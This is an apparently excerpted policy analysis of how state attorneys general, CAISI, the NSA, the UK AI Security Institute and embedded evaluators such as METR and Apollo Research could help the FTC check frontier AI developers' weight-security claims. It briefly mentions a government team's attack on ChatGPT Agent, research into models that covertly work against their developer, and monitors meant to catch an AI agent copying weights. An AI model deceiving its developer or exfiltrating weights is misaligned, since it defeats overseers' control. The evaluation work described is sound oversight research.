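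An FTC victory in court is stronger evidence against a developer when it follows a federal trial than when an appeals court upholds the agency's own decision. In a federal trial, a judge or jury hears both sides' experts and decides the facts independently. If the FTC instead decides the case in-house, the FTC Act requires the appeals court to accept the agency's findings of fact as long as evidence supports them. The appeals court could therefore leave a technical mistake in place, particularly if the developer's explanation and the FTC's were both plausible.

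A court fight over an investigation can also end without a clear answer. In April 2026 the FTC withdrew its demands for documents from Media Matters and two other groups that had also sued, after settling what it described as related claims against advertisers (Bloomberg Government, *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others*, 2026). The withdrawal did not resolve whether the demands were retaliation, so the public learned less than it would have from a final ruling.

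Published complaints and judges can't do much about the FTC's silence, because there is no complaint to read and no case to hear. The FTC could make its silence more informative by using a 6(b) study to ask all frontier developers the same questions about their weights, and publishing what it checked at each company. Uniform questions would also make it harder to single out an enemy or skip a friend. Such a study would be most useful for process claims.

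## Which other bodies could supply the expertise or independence the FTC lacks?

State attorneys general could supply most of the independence the FTC lacks, because the president cannot dismiss them. They can also force a developer to hand over its records. Most of the missing expertise is in federal technical agencies, the UK AI Security Institute and a few private evaluators, none of which can make a developer cooperate. A credible judgment on a hard security claim would probably need both a state's legal powers and engineers from one of these other organizations.

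The table compares these bodies with the FTC, and its ratings are rough judgments. The National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most secret networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian agencies and companies defend their own networks.

| Body | Technical staff | Access to the developer | Intelligence on attackers | Free from the president? | Free from the company? | Power to punish |
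|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Few | Can compel records and testimony | No public sign of any | No | Yes | Orders, with fines mainly for repeat offences |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Yes, mainly for testing models | Voluntary | Some, through other agencies | No | Partly | None |
| NSA and CISA | Yes, including experts on state hackers | Voluntary | The most | No | Yes | None |
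| State attorneys general | Few | Can compel records and testimony | Little | Yes | Yes | Fines and refunds |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Voluntary | Some, through British agencies | Mostly | Partly | None |
| Private evaluators | Yes, mainly on how models behave | Voluntary, sometimes deep | Little | Mostly | Partly | None |

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, and began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Its staff can find security flaws. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI's staff had found two in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and had built an attack that worked about half the time. But OpenAI had invited them to test that product, and they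 did not test the network where OpenAI keeps its model weights.

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had seen it.

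Even a well-run framework of this kind would reveal little about how secure a model's weights are. A tester who spends 30 days with a model can learn whether it helps people write malware, but not which employees can log in to the servers that store it. If the developer gives the tester a copy of the weights, that copy must be protected too.

CAISI would add no independence from the president either. It answers to the commerce secretary, whose department imposed the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the June order rests on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. If CAISI called a developer's security poor, outsiders would have the same doubts about its motives as about the FTC's.

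### Intelligence and cybersecurity agencies

The NSA probably knows more than any other body in the table about what state hackers can do. In April 2024, it published advice with CISA and several allied agencies on running AI systems securely, including measures to protect model weights. It has the knowledge the FTC would need to decide whether a developer's hired testers were as good as a foreign intelligence service.

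*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. If the government followed that advice, the NSA would learn much more about developers' defences, but it would also become partly responsible for them. If the NSA had helped design a developer's security, it would be judging its own work when the FTC asked whether the developer's claims were true.

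The president also controls the NSA. Trump dismissed its director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025 without giving a public reason. An NSA engineer lent to the FTC could make the FTC's findings more accurate, but customers who suspected a political motive would have no new reason to believe them.

### State attorneys general

Voters in 43 states, including California and New York, elect their attorney general. State consumer laws ban deceptive practices much as Section 5 does, and they let the attorney general demand documents before suing. They also allow financial remedies that the FTC often cannot get. In California, for example, a court can order refunds and a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation, even for a first offence.

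According to Steptoe, 34 states continued their monopoly case against Live Nation in 2026 after the Justice Department settled its own complaint mid-trial, and a jury found for the states. The case is strong evidence that states can act independently of Washington, but weaker evidence of their capacity, because they had prepared it with the Justice Department. A state that suspected a developer of lying about the security of its model weights might have to prepare its case alone.

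Steptoe reports that many people leaving the two federal antitrust agencies have gone to work for state attorneys general, and that some states have doubled or tripled their antitrust resources in three years. These figures do not cover data security, and a state with more antitrust lawyers still needs someone who can read a developer's access logs.

Elected attorneys general have political motives of their own. One who is running for governor may want to sue a famous company, and California's attorney general also has to consider that several frontier developers are important employers in the state. But there are many attorneys general, from both parties, so a developer would find it hard to win favour with all of them.

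### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The FTC would have difficulty showing that a safety framework makes a material claim to consumers, but California's attorney general does not have to show this under SB 53. The law requires large frontier developers to describe in their frameworks how they secure unreleased model weights, and it bans materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow those frameworks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation without showing that any customer read the framework.

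The law is also weaker than Section 5 because it exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A false claim can violate Section 5 even if the developer believed it. The law sets no minimum level of security either, so a developer that honestly describes weak protection complies.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so the duty would not cover a spy who only copied a model. The state is more likely to learn of weak security from an employee, because the law protects staff who work on these risks when they report serious dangers or violations to the attorney general. An engineer who knows that the two-person rule does not work could save the state months of technical investigation.

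New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Under the terms she announced, developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That department has enforced cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers since 2017, so the new office will have colleagues who already examine companies' security.

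In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws like these in court, and asked for a bill to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. But Congress could still override the state laws while strengthening federal oversight. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) points out that the September safety accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. A bill aimed at AI-specific laws would probably leave the states' general bans on deception in place, so a state could still sue over a false security claim, though it could not rely on SB 53.

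### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute has specialists in AI and hacking, and it can consult the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of Britain's signals intelligence agency. It is the only body in the table that has technical staff, some access to secret intelligence, and leaders whom the US president cannot dismiss.

The British institute has no power over American developers and tests their models because they agree to it. The British government also wants their business, and in 2025 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on using AI in public services. A harsh public verdict from the institute could therefore embarrass ministers.

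The US president might also be able to cut off the UK institute's access to models. Conner says it is unclear whether the new federal framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the institute could test them only after release.

### METR at Anthropic

The companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 agreed to let an independent outside auditor or evaluator check whether their safety controls work. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump said AI firms should police themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let evaluators into their offices on quite different terms.

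Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR would get "employee-like access". The six METR staff have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), Anthropic does not pay METR, and METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees. METR acknowledges, though, that developers have given it access to their models and free use of them.

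Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. According to a Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, it can require METR to remove information in preset categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. But Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of these categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

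METR has shown it will publish unwelcome conclusions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact that review too.

The arrangement does not appear to cover whether thieves could copy the weights. METR mainly studies what the models might do, such as speeding up AI research or acting against their developer's wishes. This work overlaps partly with security, because a monitor that detects an AI agent copying weights might also detect a human intruder using the agent's account. But METR would need different specialists to examine data centres, suppliers or staff vetting.

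Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture may not meet this standard, because in December 2025 it formed a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to business customers.

Every evaluator with deep access also becomes a target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May tried to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

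### The assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI signed up four organisations in November 2026. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their task as evaluating safeguards, monitoring and model alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend). The table shows what each will study.

| Assessor | Subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice |
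| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, and probably a test of its monitoring |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

None of these subjects is the theft of weights. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI. That is two person-years, the same as the illustrative FTC examination of one developer's defences against state hackers. A private evaluator can therefore find that much skilled labour for a single question.

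OpenAI's terms are more restrictive than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to give them more access. It can also request redactions, though Transluce can report which access requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected Transluce's conclusions. OpenAI covers computing costs but pays no fee.

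Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A published study of weight security would therefore leave out some of the most valuable weights, since a thief would probably prefer an unreleased model.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the four choices credible but argues that OpenAI has fallen short of its chief executive's September pledge of employee-level access. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

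Under the interview terms that Mowshowitz also quotes, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An FTC lawyer can question the same employees under oath and use their answers in a complaint. The FTC could also demand an evaluator's unredacted findings, and its current investigation reportedly covers METR. But if the FTC often demanded such findings, developers would have a strong reason to show evaluators less.

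Developers' safety claims are also often too vague to audit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make standardised, cleanly verifiable claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. Some security claims are easier to audit. An auditor can already check the claim that "two people must approve every access", for example, but a claim to resist state hackers is closer to the hard-to-verify claims Cotra describes.

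### Six ways to repair the FTC

| Repair | Adds capacity? | Adds independence? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff lent by technical agencies | Yes | No | The president controls the lenders |
| Standing contracts with experts | Yes | No | Few experts have no ties to developers |
| AI tools for reviewing documents and code | Yes | No | Errors, and tools made by the companies under investigation |
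| Assessors chosen by the FTC | Some | From the company only | They start work only after a settlement |
| Joint cases with states | Some | Yes | States also lack engineers |
| Published technical findings | No | Some | Trade secrets, and commissioners who can refuse to publish |

Section 8 of the 1914 FTC Act requires other departments to lend the agency employees, and give it information about companies, when the president directs them to. The FTC could use this, for example, to get four specialists from CAISI or the NSA for six months without competing for them on the job market. But the president can lend experts for a case against a company he dislikes and withhold them when he favours the company. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow people from states, universities and some nonprofits, which would be a better source for a politically sensitive case.

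Standing contracts would let the FTC call on security firms or evaluators without a new search each time. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has given itself until 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence, though a developer has an interest in how its future examiners work. Public money could free evaluators from relying on donations, but an FTC contractor would also have to give up work for the developers, and the White House budget office could object to the cost.

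AI tools are the cheapest way to add capacity. The budget office told agencies in April 2025 to adopt AI faster, and a model can already read more code and search more log entries than 10 technologists could handle. A model would be most useful for finding contradictions, because a lawyer can check each one against the original document. A model's report that it found nothing would be much less reliable. The FTC would also have to avoid sending one developer's security plans to a rival's servers, perhaps by running a downloadable model on its own machines.

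Since 2019, the FTC's data-security orders have generally let an FTC official reject the assessor a company proposes to check its compliance. The FTC could go further and choose the assessor itself. IT之家 reports that critics of Anthropic's arrangement with METR point to similar conflicts of interest in the auditing industry.

There is good evidence that auditors report more truthfully when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 of these factories. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to about half of the factories, paid those auditors from a central fund and re-measured some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely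 that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The FTC could copy this method for claims about a developer's security processes, since a second assessor can re-check an access log. The method would be harder to apply to claims that a developer can resist attacks by a foreign government, because that resistance is harder to re-measure.

Joint cases with states would add the most independence. The FTC already brings them, and in a 2024 report to Congress it supported closer work with state attorneys general. In April 2026 it told the Senate that it and Maryland had reached a settlement with Lindsay, a group of car dealers accused of advertising false prices. More than $75 million in charges may be eligible for refunds, and Maryland will administer the refunds and a civil penalty. Joint cases against AI developers could likewise get customers money that the FTC could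 not easily win alone.

A joint case also makes it harder to suppress evidence. The FTC can share confidential files with state enforcers who promise to protect them and use them only for law enforcement. If the commissioners later dropped the case, the state would still know what the engineers had found. But the commissioners decide whether to share the files, so the state would need to be involved before the White House became interested in the case.

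Publishing technical findings would let outsiders judge an FTC decision without trusting the people who made it. Cotra makes the same argument about developers' own evidence about risk. The FTC Act bans the agency from publishing trade secrets, and a detailed account of a weakness would help thieves. But the FTC could publish which claims it checked, when it checked them, and what it found. It could also state, as METR does, whether its conclusions depend on anything it had to leave out.

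### Which repairs survive Trump v. Slaughter?

All six are probably lawful after the ruling, because none of them limits the president's power to dismiss commissioners. Borrowed staff, expert contracts and AI tools would make an honest FTC more accurate, but they would also give a politically directed FTC better evidence against the companies it targets. It could still ignore what it found about companies it favors.

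Assessors chosen by the FTC would depend less on the developer but more on commissioners whom the president can dismiss. Random selection from a list of qualified firms would avoid both problems if the people who write the list are fair.

Cases that the FTC brings jointly with states best withstand presidential pressure, because the president has no power over an elected state attorney general. They would fail only if Congress or the courts displaced the state laws they rely on, or if the state could not afford engineers to assess the security claims.

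The president would find it much harder to suppress the FTC's findings if Congress required the commissioners to publish a short technical summary whenever they closed an investigation into a frontier developer's security claims. He could still dismiss the commissioners, but he could not lawfully order them to withhold the summary, so Ferguson could publish it without breaking his promise to follow lawful orders. The president could veto such a bill, and developers would object that the summary damaged companies the FTC had not accused of anything.

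Congress can do something similar without a new law. The FTC Act's secrecy rules do not stop the agency from giving its files to congressional committees, which can issue subpoenas. A committee could also ask the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to check whether the FTC had closed a case against the advice of its own technologists. The president cannot dismiss the head of that office, who serves a 15-year term. The White House could resist by claiming that its communications with the FTC are privileged, and the committee's majority would have political motives too. But the committee's staff could do some of the checking that minority commissioners used to do.
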